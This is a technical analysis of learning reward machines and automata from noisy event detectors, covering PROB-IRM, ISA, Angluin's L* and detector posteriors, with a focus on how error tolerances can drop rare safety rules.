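| Four locations in order | good | does not converge | solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 |
| Red, green, blue in order (RGB) | good | much worse | solves it at all three levels |
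| Red before green, blue at any time (RG-B) | good | much worse | solves it at all three levels |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order (RGBC) | fails | fails | solves it at all three levels |

ISA fails on RGBC even with perfect detectors, so the failure is not evidence about noise. In earlier work, ISA solved the task when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had it check for contradictions after every trace. Parac and colleagues instead collected many episodes in parallel and added all the contradicting traces at once. They attribute the failure to the resulting search being too large for ISA to finish.

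On the other five tasks, ISA's losses under noise could have two causes. False events may have led it to learn a wrong machine. Even with the right machine, ISA treats every reported event as true while the agent acts, so a false report of coffee moves the machine to the "has coffee" state, and the agent may head for the office without coffee. PROB-IRM instead keeps a probability for each machine state. The comparison measures the agents' rewards, so it can't separate the two causes.

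Another experiment in the paper helps to separate the effect of the tolerance from that of careful state tracking, at least for Coffee. Parac and colleagues ran a version of PROB-IRM that treats any event with a probability above 0.7 as certain, with all the relevant detectors at a confidence of 0.8. Like ISA, this version accepts every report as correct, but it can leave traces unexplained. It performed well, whereas ISA did badly on Coffee with only one noisy detector. This suggests the tolerance mattered more than the state tracking, although the evidence comes from a single short task.

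Even with a finite penalty, noise can increase the share of running time spent searching for machines. On the task with four locations, ILASP's search took 0.18% of PROB-IRM's total running time on average with perfect detectors. At a confidence of 0.8, it took 27% on average and 75% in the worst run.

### Errors with a pattern

The false readings in these experiments are random, but in the ten-cell office of Verginis and colleagues, the sensors report the same false office every time. No reward machine fits that data, however many states it has. Collecting more episodes only adds contradictions, so their method revises its estimate of the detector while the agent learns.

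The difference between random errors and errors with a pattern also explains the results of a study that seem at first to contradict the findings above. Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton by querying whether a given sequence belongs to the target language and whether its current automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the answer includes a sequence that it misclassifies, and the algorithm adds a state. L\* has no tolerance setting.

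Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, ran a practical version that replaces the question about the whole automaton with a test on random sequences. They generated several hundred random automata, added noise to each one's answers, and checked whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the noisy source was. Closeness here means the probability of giving the same answer on a random sequence. The study used three kinds of noise:

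- Flipped answers: the source gives the wrong answer for each sequence with a small probability. It decides this once per sequence, so asking again doesn't help.
- Changed events: the source replaces each event in the sequence with a random different one with a small probability, then answers for the altered sequence.
- A counter: the source adds a fixed number for each event and accepts every sequence whose total is zero or less, along with those that the original automaton accepts.

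With flipped answers and changed events, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy source was, but with the counter it was closer to the noisy source, so the algorithm had learned the noise. In Coffee, this kind of noise would come from a supervisor who passes every episode with at least as many coffees as office visits.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of structure in random noise. They prove that, with flipped answers, the noisy language is almost certainly one whose strings no computer program could list, and that the same holds for changed events under a weak additional assumption. An automaton can't fully represent such noise, but it can represent the regular pattern underneath. A counter, by contrast, follows a simple rule, and the algorithm can approximate it by adding states.

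The algorithm also has two limits that partly serve as a tolerance. The first is a cap on the number of rounds, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues need because the algorithm might never stop on a noisy source. Each round adds one state, so the cap also limits the size of the automaton. The second is the size of the random test, which depends on the chosen accuracy and confidence. With both parameters set to 0.05, the first test uses 74 sequences. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a correct automaton passes this test about 48% of the time, in which case the algorithm stops before adding a spurious state. If 5% are wrong, the automaton passes only about 2% of the time.

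The study also measures how well the learned automaton agrees with the original on random sequences, not how many states it has. An automaton can agree on most of them and still have many extra states, which would slow down a reinforcement learning agent. L\* chooses which sequences to ask about, whereas an agent has to carry out a sequence of events to learn its outcome.

The counter result matters for task data because errors there often have a pattern. A supervisor may misjudge the same kind of episode every time, or a detector may fail in the same place. A learner with a low tolerance will then treat the pattern as part of the task.

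## When the tolerance is too high: rare genuine events disappear

A learner that looks for the smallest automaton counts disagreements, or adds up their penalties, without distinguishing those caused by errors. If the tolerance is higher than the errors require, the learner can also leave out features of the task that few traces support. Leaving out rare events adds the least to the total, and many safety rules concern them.

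### How spare tolerance removes the hazard rule

The running example has 50 flipped labels and 8 genuine failures on a hazard after the coffee. If no agent stepped on a hazard before fetching the coffee, these 8 traces are the only correct records of a failure. In that case, a three-state automaton with no failure state disagrees with 58 traces, while the correct four-state automaton disagrees with 50. With K at the cautious value of 64, both are within the limit, so a search for the smallest automaton returns the three-state one, which omits the hazard rule.

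Any K from 50 to 57 would have kept the hazard rule. Below 50, the correct automaton exceeds the limit, and from 58 upwards the three-state automaton is allowed too. The range of good values is 8 wide because 8 traces support the rule. When labels go wrong independently, the number of flips varies between datasets, so no fixed K is reliable. The best choice, K = 53, gives the correct automaton in about 44% of datasets. K = 64 gives it in about 15%, is too small in about 2%, and loses the hazard rule in the other 83%.

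More realistic data would also contain many failures from hazards hit before the agent gets the coffee. The automaton would then keep its failure state, so dropping the arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" would save no states. A learner that minimizes only the number of states can still lose the arrow. The event "hazard" must lead from "has coffee" to one of the four states, and each choice except "failure" adds 8 disagreements. With K = 64, all four choices are allowed, including "success", so the automaton could reward the agent for breaking a decoration while carrying the coffee.

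Ties of this kind are common even without a tolerance. Ulyantsev and colleagues generated strings from random five-state automata and looked for every smallest automaton consistent with them. With 25 strings, 79 of 100 datasets had more than one solution, and with 125 strings, 14 did. In those cases the data didn't determine where some arrows should go. A tolerance creates more ties because it lets the learner ignore data that would have determined them. The encoding also stores identical strings as one, so 8 copies of "coffee, hazard" would use only one of the K places.

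The κ method of Gaglione and colleagues minimises mistakes at the size where it stops, so it doesn't lose a rule that reduces mistakes without making the formula longer. But rules usually do make a formula longer. Suppose a robot must visit the office, later visit the trash container and never enter the wet area. In 8 of 1,000 traces it visited both places in the right order but crossed the wet area, and every label is correct. Written in the obvious way, the full formula has 9 distinct subformulas, and the formula without the wet area has 5. The shorter formula misclassifies only those 8 traces, or 0.8%, so with κ at 1% the search stops at size 5 or earlier and never reaches the formula with the safety rule.

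Parac and colleagues encountered the same mechanism when they designed PROB-IRM. Earlier methods for learning reward machines add states one at a time until the machine explains every example. With finite penalties for unexplained examples, this search would stop early because it could ignore examples instead of adding states. PROB-IRM therefore gives ILASP, its rule learner, up to ten states from the start. This prevents the early stop, but the score still favours short rule sets.

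### Why nothing reports the loss

The three-state automaton is correct by the learner's criterion, because it fits the data within the tolerance K and the solver has proved that no smaller automaton does. The solver can list the strings whose labels it was free to contradict, but the list mixes flipped labels with genuine failures. The list always has exactly K entries, so it can also include strings that the automaton classifies correctly.

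PROB-IRM has a check that could in principle detect a missing rule. After each episode, it computes an error, −log(p), where p is the probability the current machine assigned to the true verdict. In the experiments, PROB-IRM searched for a new machine only when the average error exceeded 0.6. Suppose the machine lacks the hazard arrow and assigns each failure after the coffee a probability of one in a million. Each such episode then has an error of 13.8, but if these are 0.8% of episodes, they add only 0.11 to the average. They would have to make up about 4% of episodes to trigger a search on their own. The exact figure depends on the smallest probability the code allows, because the formula gives an infinite error when p is zero.

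Even after a search, PROB-IRM keeps the old machine if the missing rule is too rare to improve the score.

The agent's total reward is not a dependable warning sign, because an agent can earn more reward with a machine that differs from the true task than with the correct one. In one experiment, Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and hazard detectors noisy and compared the machine that PROB-IRM learned with a correct one written by hand. The agent with the learned machine did better. With two noisy detectors, the correct machine could drift towards "success" on false reports alone, which ended episodes too early. The learned machine drifted more slowly.

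### What a rule has to be worth under a penalty

When each unexplained trace carries a penalty, a rule survives only if the total penalty on the traces it explains exceeds the rule's length. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that in PROB-IRM, infrequent examples may look like noise and get low penalties, "risking the loss of valid but rare behaviours".

As calculated earlier, a penalty derived from the true noise rate of 5% keeps the hazard arrow by a wide margin. Eight traces support the arrow, so it would disappear only if the penalty per trace fell below 0.49 nats, which corresponds to an assumed noise rate of about 38%.

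At 5% noise, adding an arrow improves the score only if at least two traces support it, so the learner drops a rule supported by a single accident even though the noise rate is exactly right. With this many wrong labels, it is reasonable to doubt a single odd record. But the score measures only how probable a rule is, not the harm caused by missing a true one, so losing a safety rule counts the same as losing any other rule with the same support.

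Parac and colleagues also describe a case in which a penalty removes half of the task even though there is no noise. An agent can move only left or right and succeeds by reaching either A, on the left, or B, on the right. The penalties of all examples add up to 10, and each arrow in the machine adds a penalty of 6.

1. The agent reaches A. Ignoring this success would cost 10, so the learner adds an arrow for A.
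2. The agent reaches B. The two successes now carry a penalty of 5 each. A second arrow would cost 6 and ignoring B costs 5, so the machine keeps only the arrow for A.

More data can't fix this. The correct machine always scores 12 because it needs two arrows. The better of the two single-arrow machines scores 6 plus the smaller penalty, which comes to at most 11 because the penalties add up to 10. For the correct machine to win, the penalties would have to total more than 12 if A and B were equally common, more than 120 if only 5% of successes were at B, and more than 750 if only 0.8% were.

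More data can make the learner switch from one wrong machine to the other. Once the record holds one visit to A and two to B, the penalties round to 3 and 7. The machine with only B scores 9 and the machine with only A scores 13, so the learner replaces A with B. Later visits to A reverse the change. If the agent keeps producing the success that the current machine leaves out, the learner never stops switching, whereas ISA, which must explain every example, provably settles on a correct machine.

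Each switch takes more evidence than the last. Because the penalties are rounded, the success that the current machine ignores has to make up roughly 55% of the record before its penalty exceeds the other's, and the record keeps growing. The tenth machine requires 7 additional traces and the hundredth about 500 million. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice, partly because a trained agent repeats a narrow set of routes. But if the switching stops, the machine is still wrong. It rewards the agent only for reaching A, so the agent stops visiting B and the penalty for ignoring B stops rising.

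### Low budgets and lost examples

The penalty budget, the total of all penalties, determines how common an event must be for the learner to keep it. Parac and colleagues varied it on CoffeeMail, where the agent collects coffee and mail in either order and then goes to the office. With budgets of 100 and 200, the learned machines were too compact to solve the task reliably. Higher budgets gave better results but more variation between runs. The default of 3,200 is the smallest budget with which ILASP consistently finished within its 60-minute limit, so it reflects computing time rather than the noise rate or the rarest event in the task.

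The budget implies a minimum frequency for genuine events. PROB-IRM divides the weight of each example by n, the number of examples with the same verdict. The paper's definition leaves unclear whether n counts repeated traces. If it does, success, failure and unfinished each receive a third of the budget, ignoring the examples that PROB-IRM generates from its current machine. If it doesn't, verdicts whose sequences repeat often receive more of the budget, and rare sequences under the other verdicts have less weight.

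A rare sequence's penalty can be too small in two ways. ILASP's *Noisy Examples*, a page of the system's manual, specifies that a penalty must be a positive integer, so at a low budget the penalty for a rare sequence can round down to zero. A positive penalty may still be smaller than the length of the arrow that explains the sequence. In the budget experiment, an arrow had a length of 2 and each condition on it added 1, so the arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" with the conditions "hazard and no office" had a total length of 4.

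| Penalty budget | Budget per verdict | Share of a verdict's examples below which the penalty rounds to 0 | Share needed to pay for an arrow of length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 200 | 67 | 0.75% | 6% |
| 3,200 | 1,067 | 0.05% | 0.4% |

At a budget of 100, a kind of failure has to make up 12% of all failures before adding even one transition for it is worthwhile. At 3,200, less than 0.5% is enough. Weighting by verdict matters because it compares rare failures only with other failures, not with the whole dataset.

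### The cut-off and the splitting of rare evidence

PROB-IRM also discards every example with a penalty below 2 before the search begins, to make the search easier. When a budget of 3,200 is split equally among the three verdicts, each gets about 1,067, so the filter removes any sequence that accounts for less than about 0.19% of the examples with its verdict. Rounding may move this boundary a little.

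Even a share of 0.19% can do harm, because the filter looks at each distinct sequence separately and one rare event can appear in many sequences. The office grid has eight kinds of event, including mail and the four locations A to D. An agent that steps on a hazard after getting the coffee may have passed A on the way, or picked up the mail and then passed C. Eight such accidents can easily give eight different sequences.

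Sampling splits the evidence for rare events further. PROB-IRM draws ten versions of each episode and includes each reported event with its posterior probability. If an episode has four reported events with a posterior of 0.8 each, a version contains all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. On average, about four of the ten versions contain the full sequence, and the other six are spread over shorter ones. The posterior for rare events is often well below 0.8 because false alarms can outnumber real detections, so their evidence is split even more.

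Suppose PROB-IRM has stored 300 failed episodes, and in 8 of them the agent already had the coffee. PROB-IRM samples 3,000 traces from the failures. Each copy of a sequence adds 0.36 to its penalty, so a sequence needs 6 copies to reach the cut-off of 2.

- If all 8 accidents had the same sequence and the detectors were perfect, there would be 80 copies with a penalty of 28. The sequence would stay in the data and easily pay for the arrow.
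- If each accident has its own sequence of four events with a posterior of 0.8, each full sequence has about 4 copies and a penalty of 1.5. The filter removes most of them. The short version "coffee, hazard", which all 8 accidents can produce, has only about 2 copies in total.

The 8 accidents are 2.7% of the failures, 14 times the filter's cutoff, yet the filter removes most of the evidence of them. Splitting the accidents across different sequences would do little harm without the filter. A single arrow explains every sequence in which the agent steps on a hazard after getting the coffee, so ILASP would add up their penalties and reach the same total however many sequences there were.

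The cut-off also gets stricter as data accumulates. An accident that happened in only one episode has at most ten copies, and it falls below the cut-off once there are more than about 530 failed episodes. If the most common version has four copies, this happens at about 210, and a version that came up once falls below the cut-off at about 50. These numbers aren't large for PROB-IRM, which collects 32,768 steps before each update. In Coffee, where episodes are limited to 500 steps, that is at least 65 episodes.

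### What changes for the agent

PROB-IRM uses the learned machine to reward the agent on each step with the increase in the probability of being in "success" minus the increase in the probability of being in "failure". An agent that certainly has the coffee and certainly steps on a hazard receives −1 if the machine has the hazard arrow and 0 if it doesn't. Reward shaping doesn't help, because without the arrow the machine stays in "has coffee" and the shaping term is 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, the same as for any step on which nothing happens.

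In Coffee the agent still has some reason to avoid hazards, because stepping on one ends the episode and the agent loses the reward it would have earned at the office. Suppose an agent with the coffee can reach the office in 5 steps, with some chance of stepping on a hazard at the third, or in 15 steps with no risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, success is worth 0.95 on the short route and 0.86 on the long one. If failure gives a reward of −1, the short route is better only when the risk is below 4.7%. With the arrow missing, failure gives 0, and the threshold roughly doubles to 9.6%.

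If the hazard doesn't end the episode, as with the wet floor, the learned objective doesn't discourage the robot from entering it. The robot will cross the wet area whenever that route is shorter and still collect the full reward.

Accidents could bring the rule back, because an agent that breaks more decorations adds more failures to the record, and with enough failures the learner does better by including the arrow than by leaving it out. But PROB-IRM first has to start a new search, which in the earlier calculation took accidents in about 4% of episodes if nothing else raised the error. An agent that avoids most hazards to get the office reward may never have that many accidents. A learner that works from a fixed set of traces can't recover the rule this way, because it never sees new failures.

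As an agent improves, its traces can contain less evidence for a rule it already has. Parac and colleagues point out that an agent following a learned machine mostly produces near-optimal routes, so its traces may lack failures. PROB-IRM therefore adds examples generated from the current machine, which can preserve a rule only after the machine has learned it. A ceiling such as K has no such safeguard, and an event in 0.8% of traces outgrows the spare allowance only if it keeps happening at that rate. Suppose the agent learns to avoid the hazard after 1,000 traces, and the hazard then occurs in one of every 1,000 traces. After 10,000 traces in total, there are about 17 hazard traces and 44 spare disagreements, so the learner can drop the rule that the agent has been following.

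### What experiments have measured

There appears to be no published experiment that plants a rare safety rule in a task, raises the tolerance and records when the rule disappears, and the closest evidence is indirect. The formulas of Gaglione and colleagues shrank as κ rose, even on clean data, which fits the mechanism, but the results don't show which parts were missing. The budget experiment on CoffeeMail measured reward, and the lost parts were common enough that the agent visibly failed. An agent that lost only a rule about rare accidents would keep almost the same average reward.

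Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested Angluin's L\* algorithm on noisy sources and report that it can eliminate pathological behaviours that follow a regular pattern, meaning one that an automaton can describe. This is a success in their setting, because the pathological part is a defect. But a rare safety exception can also be a small regular pattern within a larger one, and the algorithm has no information to distinguish it from a defect.

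The stopping test of L\* could miss a rare rule. If a missing rule affects 0.8% of sequences, the chance that none of the 74 random sequences in the first test reveals it is 0.992⁷⁴, or about 55%. Because the test allows a few wrong answers so that a correct automaton can pass, it also lets an automaton without the rule pass.

Measuring directly how often the rule disappears may not need new training runs. Parac and colleagues have published the learned machines and ILASP logs from all their experiments, including the Coffee runs with noisy hazard detectors. Counting the machines that lack an arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" would give a first estimate.

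## Computing the noise rate from event detector statistics

The error tolerance should match the errors in the data. When those errors are wrong events, one way to measure them is to test the detector before learning starts. Someone marks which events happened on a sample of steps and compares these reference labels with the detector's reports. The comparison gives the detector's sensitivity (how often it reports an event that happened) and its specificity (how often it reports no event when none happened).

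Both are rates per step, and a learner can't use either directly as a tolerance. The probability that a report is true also depends on how often the event occurs, and the share of traces with a wrong verdict also depends on the automaton and the length of the traces.

### From detector rates to a posterior

Parac and colleagues work through an example on their office grid, which has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the base rate of coffee, meaning the share of steps on which it occurs, is 2/108, or 1.9%. The coffee detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. Over 10,800 steps, the average numbers are:

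- The agent stands on a coffee cell on 200 steps, and the detector reports coffee on 198 of them.
- On the other 10,600 steps, the detector reports coffee 106 times.
- Of the 304 reports, 198 are true, so the posterior is 198/304, or 0.65.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation as a formula:

posterior = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A detector that is right on 99% of steps is therefore wrong in about a third of its coffee reports. When it does not report coffee, however, the probability that the agent was on a coffee cell is only 0.0002.

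Reports of rarer events are much less reliable. In the running example, 8 of 1,000 Coffee traces contain a genuine hazard after the coffee. If the traces average 80 steps, the hazard's base rate is 1 in 10,000 steps. A hazard detector with the same rates of 0.99 reports about 8 real hazards and about 800 false alarms, so the posterior is about 1%. Of the 80 versions that PROB-IRM samples from the 8 accidents, fewer than one on average would contain the hazard. Applying Bayes' rule therefore removes nearly all the evidence for the hazard rule before the learner's tolerance has any effect, even though the detector rates are exactly right.

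With one detector, the posterior reaches 50% only if the false alarm rate is about as low as the base rate, which here means a specificity of 99.99%. Adding a second detector with the same rates of 0.99 and independent errors also brings the posterior to about 50% when both detectors report a hazard.

The base rate also changes as the agent learns. Suppose an untrained agent steps on a hazard once in 100 steps and a trained one once in 10,000. The posterior of a hazard report then falls from 0.50 to 0.01, although the detector is the same. If the trained agent walks a 15-step route through one coffee cell, the base rate for coffee is 1 in 15, and the posterior of a coffee report rises from 0.65 to 0.88. Parac and colleagues set the base rates from the relative occurrence of events in the environment, and they do not update the sensor model as new information arrives.

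A base rate can also depend on the stage of the task. In *RM-VLM* (2026), events come from a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text. Each event has its own true positive rate (sensitivity) and false positive rate (one minus specificity). The prior over events depends on the state of the reward machine and on which events can occur together.

### How accurate the rates have to be

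Suppose the coffee detector's true specificity is 0.95, not the assumed 0.99. Over the same 10,800 steps, the detector gives 530 false reports, and the posterior is 198/728, or 0.27. The agent still calculates 0.65, so PROB-IRM would keep false coffees in 65% of its sampled versions instead of the correct 27%.

An equally large error in the sensitivity affects the posterior much less. If the true sensitivity is 0.69, the posterior of a coffee report falls only to 0.57. The false alarm rate matters more because there are 53 times as many steps without coffee as with it, so a small increase in that rate produces many more false reports.

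Low sensitivity corrupts traces by dropping events from them. If the hazard detector misses 31% of hazards, on average 2.5 of the 8 accidents become failure traces with no hazard. Few sampled versions of these traces would restore the hazard, because the posterior probability of a hazard is close to zero when the detector reports nothing.

Sensitivity to rare events is also the hardest rate to measure. If a reviewer checks the 8 accidents and finds that the detector reported the hazard every time, the measured sensitivity is 100%. But a detector with a sensitivity of 0.69 would also report 8 out of 8 about 5% of the time, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05, so the 95% lower confidence bound is only 0.69. To show with the same confidence that the sensitivity is at least 0.99, the reviewer would need 299 hazards with no misses. At 1 hazard in 10,000 steps, that takes about 3 million steps. Staging hazards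 would reduce the number of steps, but staged hazards may be easier to detect than real ones.

Specificity takes fewer steps to estimate because almost every step is event-free. If the detector gives no false alarms on n event-free steps, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. It takes 300 such steps to show that the rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below the 0.01% that the hazard detector needs for a posterior of 50%. These counts assume that each step is an independent test, and a thousand steps in one well-lit corridor amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

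### What "80% confidence" means in the PROB-IRM experiments

Parac and colleagues describe their "sensor confidence" levels ambiguously. They call each level the probability of correct detection and describe 0.8 as a 20% error rate, but they also write that they set the sensitivity and specificity to whatever value makes the posterior equal that level.

If 0.8 were the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the posterior probability that a coffee report is correct would be only 7%. If 0.8 is the posterior, sensitivity and specificity must both be about 0.995, which gives a per-step error rate of 0.47%, or 1 step in 213.

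An ablation in the PROB-IRM paper, which is an experiment that changes or removes one part of the method, supports the second reading. A version of PROB-IRM that accepts an event only if its probability exceeds 0.7 works well with detectors at 0.8. If the posterior were 7%, this version would have rejected every report.

These detectors make mistakes on about 1 step in 200, and "80%" is the probability that a reported event actually occurred. Readers need to calculate a real detector's posterior before comparing it with these results. At coffee's base rate, a camera that is right on 95% of frames has a posterior of about 26% when it reports coffee, well below the lowest posterior in the experiments.

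A rarer event needs a better detector to reach the same confidence level. The office takes up one cell instead of two, so its detector can err only once in 429 steps to reach a posterior of 0.8. An event with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would need a detector that errs once in about 40,000 steps. An ordinary detector for a rare safety event would have a much lower posterior than any level the experiments tested, so they provide little evidence about that case.

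### From wrong steps to wrong traces

A learner with a limit on misclassified traces, such as K or κ, needs an error rate per trace. With a specificity of 0.99, a detector has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving no false report in 100 event-free steps. The other 63% of such traces contain at least one false report, but a false report may not cause a misclassification, so 63% may be too high a tolerance.

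That would be far too generous, because many false reports make no difference to the verdict. Consider a successful 15-step run of the Coffee task, with the coffee on step 5, the office on step 15 and no hazard. Suppose one detector at a time has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 and the other two are perfect. The correct four-state automaton then gives these results:

| Noisy detector | Runs with at least one detector error | Runs with the wrong final verdict |
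|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 14% | 0.9% |
| Office | 14% | 0.9% |
| Hazard | 14% | 12% |

A false coffee report does no harm here, because the agent fetches the coffee later or already has it. Coffee detection makes the verdict wrong only if the detector misses the coffee on step 5 and never reports a false one. A false hazard report moves the automaton straight to failure on 13 of the 15 steps, all except those on which the agent reaches the coffee and the office. A false office report on any of steps 5 to 14 moves the automaton to success before the agent arrives, though the final verdict doesn't show this error. Step 5 is included because the automaton also moves to success when it receives coffee and office together. This early success happens in 9.6% of the runs, and it matters for an agent that stops when it believes the task is over, such as PROB-IRM, which ends an episode once the combined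 probability of success and failure reaches 0.5.

Verginis and colleagues show the same dependence on the task with two examples in their ten-cell office, where the sensors are wrong about a single cell. In the first, the sensors report an obstacle on the free cell next to the office. No reward machine fits the data, because a good route and a route through a real obstacle both produce the sequence coffee, obstacle, office but earn different rewards. In the second, the task is to bring either coffee or water, and the sensors report coffee on the water cell. A reward machine still fits, since both drinks lead to the same reward.

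The conversion from steps to traces therefore needs an automaton. With several noisy detectors and routes of varying length, simulation is easier than algebra:

1. Collect traces with reference labels, or generate them in a simulator.
2. Change the events at random, at the measured rates of each detector.
3. Run a candidate automaton on the changed traces and count how often its verdict is wrong.

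The resulting share can serve as κ, or as K after adding a margin for chance. Repeating the simulation at both ends of each rate's confidence interval is worthwhile, because a sensitivity measured on 8 events could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.

This calculation requires the automaton, which the learner is still trying to find, and a wrong candidate gives a wrong rate. For example, an automaton that lacks the arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" ignores false hazards after the coffee, so only those on the first four steps can change its verdict. The simulated error rate is then 3.9% instead of 12%, and a tolerance set from this figure would rule out the correct automaton.

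The real data would also favour the wrong automaton. In 1,000 successful runs like this one, about 83 contain a false hazard report that changes the correct automaton's verdict to failure but leaves the other's unchanged. Only the 8 genuine accidents favour the correct automaton. A learner that counts disagreements would therefore drop the hazard rule, even if its tolerance were just large enough to accept the correct automaton. The accidents would outnumber these false alarms only if the false alarm rate were below about 0.09% per step.

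The conversion gets worse for longer tasks because more events have to be right. In another ablation, Parac and colleagues extended their task of visiting locations in a fixed order and ran it with all agents at 80% confidence. The agents performed well with up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the probability of seeing an error-free successful trace, which falls exponentially with task length.

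If each required report is true with probability 0.8, all of them are true 51% of the time for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. This decline looks too gradual to fully explain the collapse at five locations. Longer sequences are also harder to complete by chance, so the learner gets fewer successes of any kind. The experiment has no runs with perfect detectors at each length, so it can't separate the two effects.

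### Fixed thresholds

Some methods avoid working with probabilities by treating every event whose detection probability is above a fixed threshold as certain. Parac and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.7 worked on Coffee, but when they raised it to 0.9, the agent rejected every event and could not learn any reward machine.

The result is abrupt because a detector with fixed rates produces only two posteriors. At 80% confidence, every report has a posterior of 0.8 and every step without a report has one close to zero. A threshold between the two accepts all reports, and a threshold above 0.8 rejects them all. No threshold can separate correct reports from false ones, though one could if the detector gave each image a different score.

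A small error in the rates can put the posterior on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a user who believes the coffee detector has a specificity of 0.99 calculates a posterior of 0.65 and accepts every report. If the true specificity is 0.95, 73% of the accepted coffees are false. For a hazard with a posterior of 1%, the same threshold would delete all reports, including the real ones.

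Parac and colleagues conclude that thresholding needs precise knowledge of the posterior or careful tuning, and that belief updating, which keeps a probability for each state of the machine, needs neither. Their conclusion about thresholding is convincing, but the one about belief updating is too strong, because belief updating takes the posterior as input at every step. In the main experiments, the simulated detectors had known sensitivity and specificity, and no experiment varied the assumed rates separately from the true ones. A wrong posterior probably does less damage in belief updating than in thresholding, since the belief changes gradually with the posterior, but the experiments didn't test this.

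### Trained classifiers with uneven scores

The paper comes closest to realistic detectors in its ablation with trained linear classifiers, whose average F1 scores ranged from 0.94 for coffee down to 0.59 for the hazard. Over ten training runs, the hazard classifier scored between 0.40 and 0.80, the office classifier between 0.60 and 0.90, and the coffee classifier between 0.87 and 1.00. Testing one classifier once would therefore be a poor basis for estimating the hazard's error rate.

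With these detectors, neither PROB-IRM nor an agent with a correct machine written by hand reached the best possible performance on Coffee, and PROB-IRM was only slightly worse than that agent. Most of the loss therefore came from following the task with unreliable events, and only a small part from learning the machine.

An F1 score is not enough to set a tolerance, because it combines precision (the share of reports that are true) and sensitivity symmetrically. A hazard classifier with an F1 of 0.59 could detect every hazard while 58% of its reports are false, or give almost no false reports while missing 58% of the hazards. False alarms create successful traces with hazards in them, and misses create failures without hazards, so the two error rates are needed separately. Precision is also the posterior probability that a reported hazard is real at the test data's base rate, so it changes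 when the agent's behaviour changes how often hazards occur.

### Repeated reports from the same place

All these calculations treat each step as independent evidence. That is often wrong, because a detector that mistakes a red chair for a coffee machine will probably do so again on the next step.

Parac and colleagues show the effect in their own method with an example. The agent steps onto a coffee cell, and the detector's report puts the probability of the state "has coffee" at 0.65. The agent then stays on the cell for two more steps by pushing against a wall. The detector gives the same report each time, and the probability rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. The update treats each report as a separate 65% chance of having picked up a coffee, so the probability of still having none shrinks from 0.35 to 0.35² and then 0.35³.

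The correct probability depends on what causes the detector's errors. If the detector always gives the same output in the same cell, the probability should stay at 0.65. If its errors are independent between looks, three reports from one cell should raise the probability above 99.99%, because three false alarms in a row are very unlikely. One report followed by one silent look should return it to the base rate of 1.9%, but PROB-IRM's update leaves it at 0.65. The independent update can therefore be overconfident or underconfident.

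*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a small grid where the agent digs for gold and gets noisy information about which squares contain it. When the information was perfect, every method performed almost optimally. When it contained errors, thresholding and independent belief updating both lost performance in at least one of the two noise models, and independent updating did poorly overall. A version that used the fact that a square either always or never contains gold was much more robust.

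Parac and colleagues report that the problem had little practical impact in their experiments. That may be due to the tasks as much as the method. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly rarely stands still on a coffee cell, and in WaterWorld the coloured balls keep moving. A robot that patrols the same rooms all day would be much more exposed to the problem. Parac and colleagues add that a later method by Li and colleagues, which trains a recurrent neural network to model the dependence between reports, needs correct event labels during training.

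### Updating the estimate while the agent learns

Verginis and colleagues build the repeated visits into their method. Their agent keeps a probability for every pair of cell and event, for example that the third cell contains an obstacle. The learning then runs as follows:

1. After each step, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The old probability takes the place of the base rate.
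2. It counts an event as present in a cell if the probability is at least 0.5.
3. It keeps an older copy of the probabilities for labelling traces, inferring the reward machine and learning to act.
4. After each episode, it compares the two sets using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, added up over all cells and events. If the divergence reaches a threshold, the newer set replaces the older one and learning restarts with a new machine, new action values and an empty store of traces.

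The probabilities for a cell depend on how many looks gave a report and how many didn't, not on their order. They move towards the truth as long as the detector reports at different rates when the event is present and when it is absent. Verginis and colleagues support this with plots for randomly chosen detector rates but do not prove it. If the two rates are equal, the reports carry no information and the probabilities never change.

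A detector that is always wrong can be as useful as one that is always right, because an agent that has its error rates can reverse each report. In an office grid where the agent had to fetch coffee and mail and avoid an obstacle, the median run needed 776,000 training steps with a simulated detector of either kind.

The main test used 75 floor plans from a dataset of house layouts. The agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. When it updated its probabilities, it inferred a reward machine on all 75 plans under four detector models, and the median run took 40,100 to 48,900 steps to learn the task. An agent that started from random probabilities and never updated them did so on only 63 plans, with a median of 189,900 steps. Verginis and colleagues removed the other 12 because the inference took too long. The number of restarts averaged between 1.6 and 6.6 and was higher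 for less informative detectors. In a separate simulation, the probabilities settled after about 500 updates.

This is strong evidence that updating beats not updating, but the comparison agent was a weak baseline because its beliefs about its surroundings were random. The simulated detectors also followed exactly the rates that the agent assumed, and their errors were independent from one look to the next. Verginis and colleagues leave detectors that don't match their assumed rates to future work.

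For a fixed map, a moderate mismatch between the assumed and true detector rates may not matter much. Suppose the agent assumes a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. In a cell without coffee, each false report multiplies the odds of coffee by 99 and each look without a report divides them by 99. The probability of coffee still falls towards zero over many looks if fewer than half of the looks produce a false report, as with a true specificity of 0.95. After a single report, however, the same mistake raised the probability from 0.27 to 0.65.

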